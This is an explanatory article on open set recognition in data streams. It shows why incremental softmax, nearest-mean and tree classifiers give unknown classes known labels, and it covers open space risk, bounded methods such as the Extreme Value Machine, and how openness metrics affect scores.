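# Open set recognition in drifting data streams: why incremental classifiers mislabel unknown classes

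## What is open set recognition, and what does a data stream add to it?

Open set recognition is a machine learning classification task in which some inputs belong to categories absent from the training data. The model must label inputs from the categories it was trained on and mark the rest as "unknown". Researchers have mostly studied the task on fixed collections of images or records. In a data stream, samples keep arriving, the known categories change, and new ones appear without notice.

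*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) describes an electronic insect trap that produces such a stream. When an insect flies through an infrared beam, its wings and body block part of the light, and a sensor records the flicker as a signal a few tenths of a second long. Software reduces each signal to 33 numbers, or features, that describe its frequency spectrum, and a classifier uses them to predict the species. The trap captures target species, such as disease-carrying mosquitoes, and frees all others, including pollinators.

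Suppose the designers trained the classifier on two mosquito species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex quinquefasciatus*, and then hung the trap in a garden with bees. Each flight through the beam is a sample, and each species is a class. The two mosquito species are known classes because the classifier has received labelled examples of them (samples that come with their true class). The bee is an unknown class. If the classifier can only choose between the two known classes, it will label the bee as a mosquito, and the trap may capture an insect it was not meant to catch.

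### Classifying the known and rejecting the unknown

A closed-set classifier must give every input one of its known labels. It relies on the closed-set assumption that every sample it will ever receive belongs to the set of known classes, $C_K = \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}$. Given an input $x$, it typically computes a probability $p(y|x)$ for each $y$ in $C_K$ and picks the label with the largest. These probabilities sum to one for any $x$. As *Resilience to the Flowing Unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) points out, the classifier therefore assigns a known label even in regions of the input space with no training data, which the paper calls over-occupied space. Any sample from the set of unknown classes, $C_U$, which shares no member with $C_K$, gets a wrong label.

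Open set recognition drops the assumption that every sample belongs to a known class. For each sample, the model returns either a label from $C_K$ or the output "unknown". It must classify the known classes correctly and reject the unknown ones, which is difficult because the easy ways to meet one requirement fail the other. A model that rejects everything never mistakes a bee for a mosquito, but it also rejects every mosquito, while a closed-set classifier accepts every mosquito but gives the bee a known label too. The survey *Managing the unknown in machine learning* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) credits the definition to a 2013 paper by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha, Sapkota and Boult.

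The survey also separates open set recognition from three neighbouring tasks, whose names the literature often mixes up.

Novelty detection only classifies each example as "normal" or "novel". The model usually learns from normal data without class labels, and is tested on this distinction, not on identifying classes such as mosquito species.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a sample comes from the distribution that produced the training data. A sample from a known class can fall outside that distribution if it looks different from the training examples. Tests of out-of-distribution detection usually treat one whole dataset as in-distribution and other datasets as out-of-distribution, whereas tests of open set recognition split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. Some out-of-distribution detection methods also train on out-of-distribution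 examples, which open set recognition rules out.

An open-world recognition model must do everything an open set recognition model does and then learn the unknown classes. Its output therefore includes labels it learned after its first training, and testing it requires a series of learning steps to check whether it retains the old classes as it adds new ones.

These distinctions are less firm in work on streams. The survey notes that stream researchers use "concept evolution" for a version of novelty detection in which the model also adapts to the new classes. This is close to open-world recognition, so it is safer to classify a method by its output than by its name.

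### Samples now, labels later

A data stream is an ordered sequence of samples $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with no planned end, so there is never a complete dataset to train on. An incremental classifier updates its model sample by sample or batch by batch, without retraining on all past data. Souza and colleagues give the example of the Very Fast Decision Tree, which keeps statistics at the leaves of a decision tree. Each new labelled example updates the statistics at one leaf and can then be discarded. The leaf splits in two when its statistics justify a split. Many methods work on chunks, which are batches of consecutive samples. With chunks of length $L$, the $n$th chunk runs from sample $(n-1)L+1$ to sample $nL$.

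Stream classifiers discard samples because memory and time are limited. A classifier that falls behind the stream can only skip new data or store them and risk running out of memory, according to *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026). However, in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) argue that memory and computing power are far less scarce than when the field began, and cite results in which ordinary classifiers, retrained on stored samples, often did better than incremental ones. The size of common benchmarks lends some support to their argument. Of the 16 popular stream datasets that Souza and colleagues reviewed, only two had more than a million samples and more than half had fewer than 50,000. Storage is still of limited help, because a classifier cannot learn a stored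 sample's class from the sample alone if it has no label.

Most experiments avoid that problem by their design. The standard evaluation is test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation: the model predicts a sample, the experimenter scores the prediction against the true label, and the model then uses the same sample and label for an update. After $t$ samples the error is the average loss so far,

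$$P_e(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \text{loss}(y_k, \hat{y}_k),$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction and $y_k$ the truth. The procedure makes good use of scarce data, since every sample serves for testing and for training. It also has an odd side effect on open set recognition. Once the model has guessed at its first bee, it receives the label "bee", and from then on the bee is a known class. To study rejection at all, experimenters have to withhold or alter some labels. In *Resilience to the Flowing Unknown*, Barcina-Blanco and colleagues merged all unknown classes under a single label, "unknown", and supplied that label straight after each prediction.

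Outside the laboratory, labels seldom arrive this promptly. Label delay, or verification latency, is the time between the arrival of a sample and that of its true label. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) distinguish immediate labels, delayed labels and labels that never arrive, and they found that label delay was the least studied of the main difficulties of streams. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that test-then-train assumes immediate labels, which production systems rarely have.

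Souza and colleagues knew the species behind every signal only because each of their collecting devices held a single species. With a trap in a garden, somebody would have to examine the catch to identify the species. The trap frees the insects that the classifier rejects, so nobody can examine them and their samples never get labels.

### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the stream. With $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the label, Gower-Winter and Krempl write it as

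$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,Y).$$

The joint distribution is a product, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X)$, and either factor can change. Virtual drift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs; in the pure case the trap meets a different mix of signals, but each signal still points to the same species. Real drift is a change in $P(Y|X)$, so that the same signal now points to a different species. (Usage varies. Oliveira and colleagues apply "virtual drift" to a change in $P(X|Y)$, the distribution of inputs within a class, and such a change can alter both factors at once.)

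Temperature has this effect on mosquitoes because it changes how fast they beat their wings. Souza and colleagues compared females of *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex quinquefasciatus* at six temperatures from 24 °C to 34 °C. The wing-beat frequencies of the two species overlapped by 23% on average within a single temperature, and by 36% when all temperatures were pooled. Some frequencies are therefore more typical of one species on a cool day and of the other on a warm day. Using all 33 features, a separate classifier for each temperature averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 84% for a single classifier trained on all the data. At 24 °C, the accuracies were 86% and 66%. These figures come from ordinary cross-validation rather than a test on a stream, so they show how much the drift matters but not how well any method copes with it.

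Drift also differs in its timing. The same researchers built test streams by ordering their recordings by temperature. In an abrupt drift, the temperature drops at once from 30 °C to 20 °C. In a gradual drift, recordings from 35 °C and 23 °C alternate until only the 23 °C ones remain. An incremental drift passes through all the steps between 20 °C and 40 °C (many writers, including Gower-Winter and Krempl, do not separate it from gradual drift). A recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as when the climb from 20 °C to 40 °C starts over. The insects' response to temperature in these streams is real, but the researchers chose the schedule, which has the advantage that the time of each drift is known.

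### How a new class differs from drift

A hypothetical trap that measures only wing-beat frequency illustrates the formal difference. Its classifier is trained on two species: A, which beats its wings at 350 to 450 Hz, and B, which beats them at 550 to 650 Hz. The two species are equally common, each species' frequencies are spread evenly across its range, and the classifier's boundary is at 500 Hz.

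If the A insects become concentrated in the upper half of their frequency range, $P(X)$ changes, but an insect at 425 Hz still belongs to class A. This is called virtual drift, and the classifier still works.

If the species swap frequencies, so that 400 Hz means B and 600 Hz means A, $P(X)$ is unchanged but $P(Y|X)$ reverses. This is real drift, and Souza and colleagues observe that this form of it cannot be detected from unlabelled samples, because the inputs look the same. The classifier is now wrong every time, but its label set still contains both classes, so training on fresh labelled examples will correct it.

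Finally, the two species could return to their original frequencies while a third, C, arrives at 750 to 850 Hz. $P(X)$ changes, as in virtual drift, and 400 Hz and 600 Hz still indicate the same species as before. But the set of possible labels has grown from {A, B} to {A, B, C}. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues formally characterize the open set problem in streams by this kind of change in the support of $Y$, the set of labels that can occur. Wherever the 500 Hz boundary is moved, the classifier will still label 800 Hz as A or B.

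The data-stream literature calls the appearance of new classes concept evolution. Whether this is separate from drift depends partly on definitions. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, notes that a new class changes $P(X)$ even before anyone has labelled it, and so can count as a special case of drift. This is mathematically consistent, because if $Y$ ranges over every species in the world, the arrival of C adds no new label and only raises the probability of C from zero. The label set grows only relative to what a model has learned. Komorniczak's view works for a detector that has to raise an alarm when something changes. But a classifier needs the distinction, because drift in A or B requires adjusting an old class, while the arrival of C requires rejection now and perhaps a new label later. The frequencies alone may not show which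 has happened. If half of the B insects had moved to 750 to 850 Hz, the trap could have recorded the same signals.

Since "unknown" describes what a model has learned, a class can be unknown even when nothing in the stream has changed. The largest of the insect datasets, for example, holds 905,145 samples in 24 classes. Souza and colleagues recommend it for testing novelty detection because new classes emerge in it over time, yet they shuffled it into a uniformly random order and describe it as free of drift. New classes can still emerge because some are rare. One class, psilid, has only 17 samples, so in a random order about 50,000 other samples will on average appear before the first of them. A method that looks for new classes only after the distribution changes would have no change to trigger its search.

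### Rejection in a moving stream

With a fixed dataset, a designer can fit the region that counts as "mosquito" around the training samples once. In the garden, the region has to move as the temperature changes, or the trap will start to reject mosquitoes when the weather turns warm. A region wide enough for every temperature from 20 °C to 40 °C avoids this, but makes other insects more likely to be classified as mosquitoes.

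A stream also has no marked point at which training ends and unknown classes become possible. An example stream from Komorniczak begins with two known classes. Five new classes appear over 100 chunks, and the known classes also drift in the 50th chunk. A method has to be ready to reject samples at any time, and the fraction it should reject varies over the stream.

Then there is the question of what to do with the rejected samples. A single odd signal may be noise, while a few hundred similar ones probably deserve a name. Methods that look for such groups usually keep rejected samples in a buffer, and as Komorniczak notes, storing their full feature vectors costs memory. The framework in *Resilience to the Flowing Unknown* includes a module that inspects the buffer and decides whether a new class has formed. If so, the classifier learns it, and what was unknown becomes known. (The experiments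 in the paper did without this module, since the true labels arrived at once.)

A known class can also become unknown. To save memory, a model may drop a class that has not appeared for a long time, and Oliveira and colleagues call such a class recurring when it returns. For example, a mosquito that disappears every winter may be treated as unknown in spring, even though the model once had thousands of labelled examples of it.

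Samples that the model wrongly accepts as known never reach the buffer. In the framework of Barcina-Blanco and colleagues, every accepted sample instead updates the clusters that the system uses to assess the next one, without needing a label. A bee accepted as a mosquito therefore shifts these clusters and can make the next bee slightly easier to accept.

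## Why does a classifier that keeps learning still give unknown classes a known label?

Until the incremental classifier in the garden trap receives a labelled bee, it can only give a bee one of its two mosquito labels. The labelled bee adds a third class, which helps with bees but not with the next new species, so a wasp will get one of those three labels. Learning the bee class can also damage what the classifier had learned about mosquitoes.

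Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Extreme Value Machine* that a system must identify a new class before it can learn that class. A closed-set classifier cannot reliably do this, even if it learns incrementally.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

Softmax regression is a simple classifier that suits incremental training. It keeps a list of weights $w_k$ for each known class $y_k$. Given a sample's features $\phi(x)$, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score for the class, called a logit: $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

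$$p(y_k|x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax denominator sums over only the $N$ known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one and the largest is at least $1/N$. Softmax also discards how well the classes fit in absolute terms, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −50 and −52 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0.

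Take a classifier with a single measurement $x$ and two known classes, A centred on $x = 1$ and B centred on $x = -1$. Its features are $(1, x)$, where the constant 1 allows each class a fixed offset. Suppose training has produced the weights $(0, 1)$ for A and $(0, -1)$ for B, so that the logits are $x$ and $-x$. The probability of A is then

$$p(A|x) = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}.$$

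At A's centre, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 for A. Suppose an unknown class C then appears at $x = 10$, far from anything in the training data. The formula gives it a probability of 0.999999998 for A, so the classifier is more confident that C belongs to A than it is about a typical member of A.

### Why a confidence threshold does not catch it

Rejecting samples whose largest probability falls below a threshold does not solve the problem in this example. The largest probability is 0.5 at $x = 0$ and rises in both directions. A threshold of 0.9 rejects everything between about −1.1 and 1.1, including the centres of both known classes, but accepts C. Any threshold high enough to reject $x = 10$ also rejects every sample between −10 and 10.

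The threshold does work for an unknown class that falls between A and B, say at $x = 0.2$. Low confidence indicates that a sample is close to a boundary between known classes, and C is far from that boundary.

More flexible models can have the same defect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of it for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. If you start at almost any point and keep moving directly away from the origin, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. There the logits change linearly with distance, so the lead of the fastest-growing logit over the others keeps increasing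 and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region.

Hein and colleagues point out that softmax thresholds cannot detect these inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, cannot detect them either, because logits that grow without limit still do so after division. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. However, Hein and colleagues report that neural networks also give confident predictions on many unrelated images.

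Their comparison with radial basis function (RBF) networks separates the forced choice of a known class from high confidence in that choice. Each logit in an RBF network is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$, one for each training sample $x_l$. Far from all the training samples, every term shrinks towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. The softmax output still covers only known classes, but a confidence threshold would flag C as unknown. The high confidence in the earlier example came from logits that grow with distance.

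Researchers have tried to give ordinary networks the same property. Hein and colleagues added noise images to each training batch, in equal number to the real ones, and penalised confident predictions on them. A stronger version first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with a similar error rate on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. In the example, an extra output with logit $x^2 - 3$ would have that effect, because its value is −2 at $x = 1$, below A's logit, and 97 at $x = 10$, far above it.

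*Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, by Bendale and Boult, introduced OpenMax, which uses the activation pattern in a network's penultimate layer to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, OpenMax rejected unknown images significantly better than a softmax threshold did.

### Open space risk

The region that A claims in the example has no outer edge. It starts at $x = 0$ and runs to infinity, though A's training data might all lie between 0 and 2. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), proposed a measure of this excess. They call the space far from the known data open space, $O$. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 wherever the model assigns the class in question and 0 elsewhere, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the open space and the class's training samples. The open space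 risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

the fraction of the class's labelled territory that lies in open space.

A ball in one dimension is an interval. If $S_o$ runs from −10 to 10, class A's region covers a length of 10, of which the stretch from 2 to 10 is open space, so the risk is 0.8. If $S_o$ runs from −100 to 100, the risk is 0.98. For a region without an outer edge, the risk approaches 1 as the ball grows.

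The risk approaches 1 much faster with more features. Scheirer and colleagues considered a class that takes everything on one side of a plane, as in a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places its boundary as far as possible from the training samples on both sides. If the training data fit in a ball of radius $r_y$ and the outer ball has radius $r_o$, the risk with $d$ features is about $1 - (r_y/r_o)^d$. With the insect trap's 33 features and an outer ball only twice as wide, the risk differs from 1 by about one part in nine billion.

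Over-occupied space is the region itself, and open space risk measures its relative size. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) uses the term "over-occupied space" for SVMs trained under the closed-set assumption. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) calls the part assigned to a single class "positively labeled open space".

Scheirer and colleagues justify the measure by a principle of indifference. Far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so labelling more of that space is riskier. They present their formula as only one possibility. It leaves out how serious different errors are, and it counts every part of open space equally, whether or not an unknown class ever appears there. It also does not capture the risk from an unknown class that overlaps a known one. A model with zero open space risk would still accept a harmless insect whose signals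 look like those of *Aedes aegypti*.

A model that rejects everything labels no open space at all. For this reason, Scheirer and colleagues define open set recognition as minimising the sum

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f),$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Ordinary training minimises only the second term, perhaps with a penalty on complex models. It has no reason to give up territory where there are no training samples to get wrong.

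### What happens when the labels arrive

Suppose somebody now labels the samples at $x = 10$. The classifier adds C as a third class with weights $(0, 0)$ and learns by stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the weights a little after each sample. For a sample with true class $y$, the weights of every class change by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k)\,\phi(x),$$

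where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_k$ is the current probability of class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The true class gains in proportion to how badly the model underestimated it, while the others lose in proportion to their own probability.

The table shows the logits of A and C as six labelled samples of C arrive in a row, all at $x = 10$, with a learning rate of 0.01. The classifier gives class B almost no probability there, so B's weights barely change.

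| C samples seen | A at $x = 10$ | C at $x = 10$ | A at $x = 1$ | C at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8.99 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 7.98 | 2.02 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6.97 | 3.03 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.98 | 4.02 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 4.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.54 | 5.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

After five samples, the classifier labels A's centre, $x = 1$, as C and C's centre, $x = 10$, as A. After six, it correctly labels $x = 10$ as C, but it still labels $x = 1$ as C, by 0.59 to 0.41. It now labels every point above $x = -0.04$ as C and every point below as B, so it no longer outputs A.

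The damage happens because the classes share features. An update at $x = 10$ changes the weights in proportion to $(1, 10)$, and the same weights determine the logits at $x = 1$. The first update raises C's logit by 1.01 at $x = 10$ and by 0.11 at $x = 1$, and lowers A's by the same amounts. A led by only 1 at its own centre, so a few such updates erase its lead.

This is an illustration, and I chose its numbers to make the effect easy to follow.

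A real stream would usually mix the classes, and interleaved A samples would reduce the damage by pulling the weights back, though the correction can be slow. After ten more samples labelled A at $x = 1$, the model would again assign A's centre to A, but by then it would also assign $x = 10$ to A again. The model can separate all three classes, for example with logits of $x$ for A, $-x$ for B and $2x - 5$ for C, but it needs a longer and better mixed run of samples to learn to do so.

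Scheirer and colleagues describe a related effect in SVMs, where one more training sample can tilt the boundary between two classes. The tilt makes little difference among the training data but moves the boundary a long way in open space. In deep networks, updates also change the features themselves, which is another way forgetting can happen.

Even if the classifier learned to recognise C perfectly, that would not enable it to reject unknown classes. After the six updates, it gives a fourth class D at $x = -10$ the label B with a probability above 0.99999. The same limitation applies when the learned label is "unknown", as it was for the merged classes in the stream experiments of Barcina-Blanco and colleagues. Their incremental softmax classifier learned "unknown" from labelled examples, as it would any other class, so its accuracy on those samples does not measure its ability to reject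 classes that nobody has labelled.

### Nearest-mean classifiers and decision trees

A nearest-mean classifier stores the mean of each class's training samples and gives a new sample the label of the closest mean. To add class C, it computes one more mean, at $x = 10$, and leaves those of A and B unchanged. A sample at A's mean is therefore still labelled A, and the boundary between A and C is halfway between their means, at 5.5.

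The classifier still divides the whole line among its classes, so everything above 5.5 is now C. Turning distances into probabilities does not help. If each logit is minus half the squared distance to the class mean, the model for A and B gives the same probabilities as the softmax example, because the $x^2$ terms cancel and leave $x$ and $-x$. Bendale and Boult warn in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015) that, after softmax normalisation, the nearest mean has a probability near 1 for points far from all the means. Adding a class to the softmax sum also changes the probabilities, which makes a fixed threshold harder to interpret.

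An incremental decision tree also gives unknown classes a known label, but its predictions change more slowly than the softmax classifier's. The tree splits the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and the outermost boxes have no outer edge. Suppose one leaf covers everything above $x = 0$, has received 1,000 samples of A, and predicts its most frequent class. A sample at $x = 10$ gets label A, and if the tree uses class frequencies as probabilities, A gets a probability of 1. After six labelled C samples, the leaf still predicts A because A leads by 1,000 to 6. With enough C samples the leaf will split, perhaps at $x = 5$, and the upper part will become C. This protects A better than the softmax updates did, but the tree takes longer to learn C, and C's new box also extends to infinity.

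### Putting an outer edge on a class

Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel plane to a linear SVM and accepts only samples between the two planes. The planes start at the extremes of the class's training samples, and an optimisation then moves them to balance open space risk against training error. In the one-dimensional example, the planes would be two points, such as 0 and 2, and the model would reject C.

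In one test, Scheirer and colleagues trained each classifier on 70 images of one class and 14 from each of five others, then tested it on images from 88 classes. They scored the classifiers by F-measure, which combines the share of a class's samples that the classifier accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. The 1-vs-set machines scored higher than ordinary linear SVMs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of their comparisons.

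With more than one feature, however, the slab between two parallel planes extends forever along them. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* counts this unbounded extent as remaining open space risk, although the slab looks safe by the relative measure because its share of a ball tends to zero as the ball grows. Later models therefore made the probability of a class fall as a sample moves away from the data in any direction. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016) gives conditions under which an SVM with RBF terms keeps its known region bounded. These conditions are needed because the RBF terms vanish far from the data, leaving only a constant. If that constant is positive, the SVM labels all of distant space as the class.

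For a system that has to add classes, Bendale and Boult modified the nearest-mean classifier. Their Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm scores a sample for class $i$ by

$$\hat f_i(x) = \frac{\Gamma(m/2 + 1)}{\pi^{m/2}\tau^m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\|W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i\|\right).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the class mean and $W$ is a learned matrix that reduces the features to $m$ dimensions. The factor in front is one over the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball of radius $\tau$, which is the same for every class and so does not affect the decision. The term in brackets is largest at the class mean, falls steadily with distance, and reaches zero at distance $\tau$. The algorithm picks the class with the highest score and rejects the sample if no score is positive.

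With $\tau = 2$ and no change to the features, the example classifier accepts samples between −3 and 3 and rejects C at $x = 10$. Once C has labels, the classifier also accepts samples between 8 and 12, around C's mean. It still rejects a later unknown class at $x = 20$. Unlike softmax scores, these scores do not have to sum to one, so they can all be too low for acceptance at once.

Bendale and Boult tested the algorithm on ImageNet images from 1,000 categories. In the larger experiment they learned $W$ on 200 categories, added 300 more in three steps, and tested with up to 500 unknown categories. With no unknown categories, the algorithm performed about as well as the ordinary nearest-mean classifier. With 500 known and 500 unknown categories, its accuracy was almost 74% better.

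That gap partly reflects the scoring. The correct answer for every unknown category was "unknown", so a classifier that cannot output it was bound to be wrong on all of them. The test supports the narrower conclusion that a distance limit can let a classifier reject unknown classes without performing much worse on known ones. It does not show how the algorithm would perform on a stream, because the researchers kept $W$ fixed after the initial training, supplied perfect labels for each new category, and did not feed the algorithm's own mistakes back into its training. They expected such errors to compound if a system learned from its own outputs.

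The need to recognise known classes also limits the choice of $\tau$. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold can reduce open space risk to any desired level, but note that at zero risk the model may recognise little beyond its training samples. They chose $\tau$ by treating some training categories as unknown and requiring at least 90% recall.

### The Extreme Value Machine

Nearest Non-Outlier gives every class the same radius around a single mean, which suits neither a tightly clustered class nor a scattered one. The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues fits a separate region around individual training samples. For a sample $x_i$ of class A, it finds the $\tau$ nearest samples of other classes and halves their distances from $x_i$ (here $\tau$ is a number of samples, not a radius). Each half-distance estimates how far A could extend from $x_i$ before meeting another class.

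Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, says which distributions the smallest of many such distances can follow. Since distances cannot fall below zero, the answer under the theory's assumptions is a Weibull distribution, which has a scale $\lambda_i$ and a shape $\kappa_i$. The algorithm fits both to the half-distances. The probability that a new sample $x'$ falls within the region of $x_i$ is then

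$$\Psi(x_i, x'; \kappa_i, \lambda_i) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\|x_i - x'\|}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right).$$

This inclusion function equals 1 at $x_i$ and falls towards zero with distance. The score $\hat P(C_l|x')$ of a class $C_l$ is the largest value that any of its stored samples gives, or an average of the few largest. The decision rule is

$$y^* = \begin{cases} \arg\max_l \hat P(C_l|x') & \text{if the largest } \hat P(C_l|x') \geq \delta,\\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

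If a stored sample of class A at $x = 1$ has a fitted scale of 1 and a shape of 2, its inclusion half a unit away is 0.78. At $x = 10$, its inclusion is $e^{-81}$, or about $10^{-35}$, which leads to rejection with any sensible $\delta$.

However, the scale depends on where the other known classes are. If B's samples lay at $x = -100$ instead of −1, the half-distance would be 50.5. With that scale and the same shape, the inclusion at $x = 10$ would be 0.97, and the model would accept C as A. So the edge of a class stays close to its data only where another known class is fairly near. A trap trained on two very different insects could accept a wide range of species between and around them.

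Storing every training sample would take a lot of memory, so the algorithm selects a small set that covers each class. It treats a sample as redundant if another stored sample of the same class gives it an inclusion of at least 0.5. The samples it keeps are called extreme vectors. When a new batch of labelled data arrives, the algorithm fits inclusion functions to the new samples, using the existing extreme vectors and the rest of the batch for comparison. It then repeats the selection over the old extreme vectors and the new samples together. A new class therefore adds its own regions instead of changing weights that all the classes share.

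Rudd and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 4,096 features from AlexNet, an image recognition network. The model started with 50 known classes and gained 50 at a time until it had 200. At each step they tested it with 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 unknown classes. Its accuracy and F-measure were higher than Nearest Non-Outlier's in every test.

In that comparison, Nearest Non-Outlier used Euclidean distance and the Extreme Value Machine used cosine similarity, because each performed poorly with the other's measure. With cosine similarity, Nearest Non-Outlier rejected nearly everything. How well a bounded region works therefore depends on the distance measure used to define it.

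Memory use grew with the number of classes. The model kept 16,309 of the first 64,817 training samples, and by the end it kept 74,845 of 255,224 (29%). For a stream with no planned end, it would need the fixed limit on extreme vectors that Rudd and colleagues also describe. The number of neighbouring samples $\tau$ also needs tuning, because the theory gives no rule for choosing it. The ImageNet experiment set $\tau$ to 33,998, about half the initial training set. Rudd and colleagues found this large value surprising, and suggested that with so many dimensions, a class can have a boundary in many more directions.

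The test added classes but did not change the old ones, and the theory behind the model also assumes that samples are independent draws from stable, well-defined class distributions. The update has no rule for removing extreme vectors by age. Suppose class A drifts from $x = 1$ to $x = 4$. With the scale and shape above, the stored sample at $x = 1$ gives the new position an inclusion of $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001, so the model rejects A as unknown until labelled samples arrive from the new position.

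Those labels add extreme vectors at $x = 4$, but the old one at $x = 1$ can remain because no newer A sample covers it. That vector's inclusion at its own position is always 1, whatever its scale. If B later drifts to $x = 1$, the outdated vector will still give B's samples there the highest possible score for A.

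## How is such a system scored when the share of unknown classes varies?

Nearest Non-Outlier's lead over the ordinary nearest-mean classifier depended on how many unknown categories the test included. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which categories were unknown and how the experimenter counted errors.

### β, openness and the unknown-sample share

With $k$ known and $u$ unknown classes, the unknown-class ratio is

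$$\beta = \frac{u}{k+u}.$$

A test with ten classes has β = 0.2 if eight are known and β = 0.8 if two are known.

Many papers on fixed datasets report openness instead, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the model has to recognise. If the targets are the $k$ known classes and the test adds $u$ unknown ones, openness is $1 - \sqrt{2k/(2k+u)}$. With eight known classes out of ten, openness is about 0.06, and with two it is about 0.42. A test with two known classes would need 96 unknown ones to reach an openness of 0.8.

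Published formulas for openness also differ. *Informed Mixing* (2025) defines it as $\sqrt{2k/(k+u)}$, where $k$ is the number of known classes and $u$ is the number of unknown classes. Taken literally, this gives 1.26 for eight known and two unknown classes and 0.63 for two known and eight unknown, so the value falls as more classes become unknown. Reporting $k$ and $u$ avoids the confusion.

Both measures count classes. The unknown-sample share counts samples:

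$$q = \frac{n_U}{n_K + n_U},$$

where $n_K$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of known-class and unknown-class samples in the test. In the benchmark of Barcina-Blanco and colleagues, the test stream contains 20% of each known class's samples and 10% of each unknown class's. If all classes are equally large, β = 0.2 corresponds to a share of 11%, and β = 0.75 to 60%.

The unknown share of classes (β) and the unknown share of samples can also change independently. *Synthetic Non-stationary Data Streams for Recognition of the Unknown* (Komorniczak, 2025) uses streams that start with two known classes and gain four more, one at a time. The newest class is always unknown and makes up about 20% of each chunk, while the model receives labels for the earlier ones. As classes are added, β falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if it counts only the classes that have appeared so far, but the unknown share of samples hardly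 changes.

None of these numbers measures how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) describes one test with 116 known dog classes and 166 unknown non-animal classes, and another with 151 known and 164 unknown classes drawn from the same broad groups. β is 0.59 in the dog test and 0.52 in the mixed one, not counting the extra classes supplied in training as examples of what to reject. Yet Palechor et al. designed the dog test to be easier for rejection, because furniture, for example, looks less like a dog than another animal does.

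### What the sample share does to a score

Take a closed-set classifier that labels 95% of known-class samples correctly. It gets every unknown sample wrong, so its overall accuracy is $0.95(1-q)$. Now take a detector that rejects 80% of unknown samples and wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. Its precision, the fraction of its rejections that are correct, is

$$\frac{0.8q}{0.8q + 0.05(1-q)}.$$

| Unknown-sample share | Closed-set classifier: overall accuracy | Detector: precision of rejections |
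|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 14% |
| 5% | 90% | 46% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 94% |

Both models stay the same in every row. When unknown classes make up 1% of 10,000 samples, the detector catches 80 of the 100 unknown samples and also rejects 495 of the 9,900 known ones. If the insect trap stored its rejected signals so that they could be searched for new species, 86% of the stored signals would come from mosquitoes.

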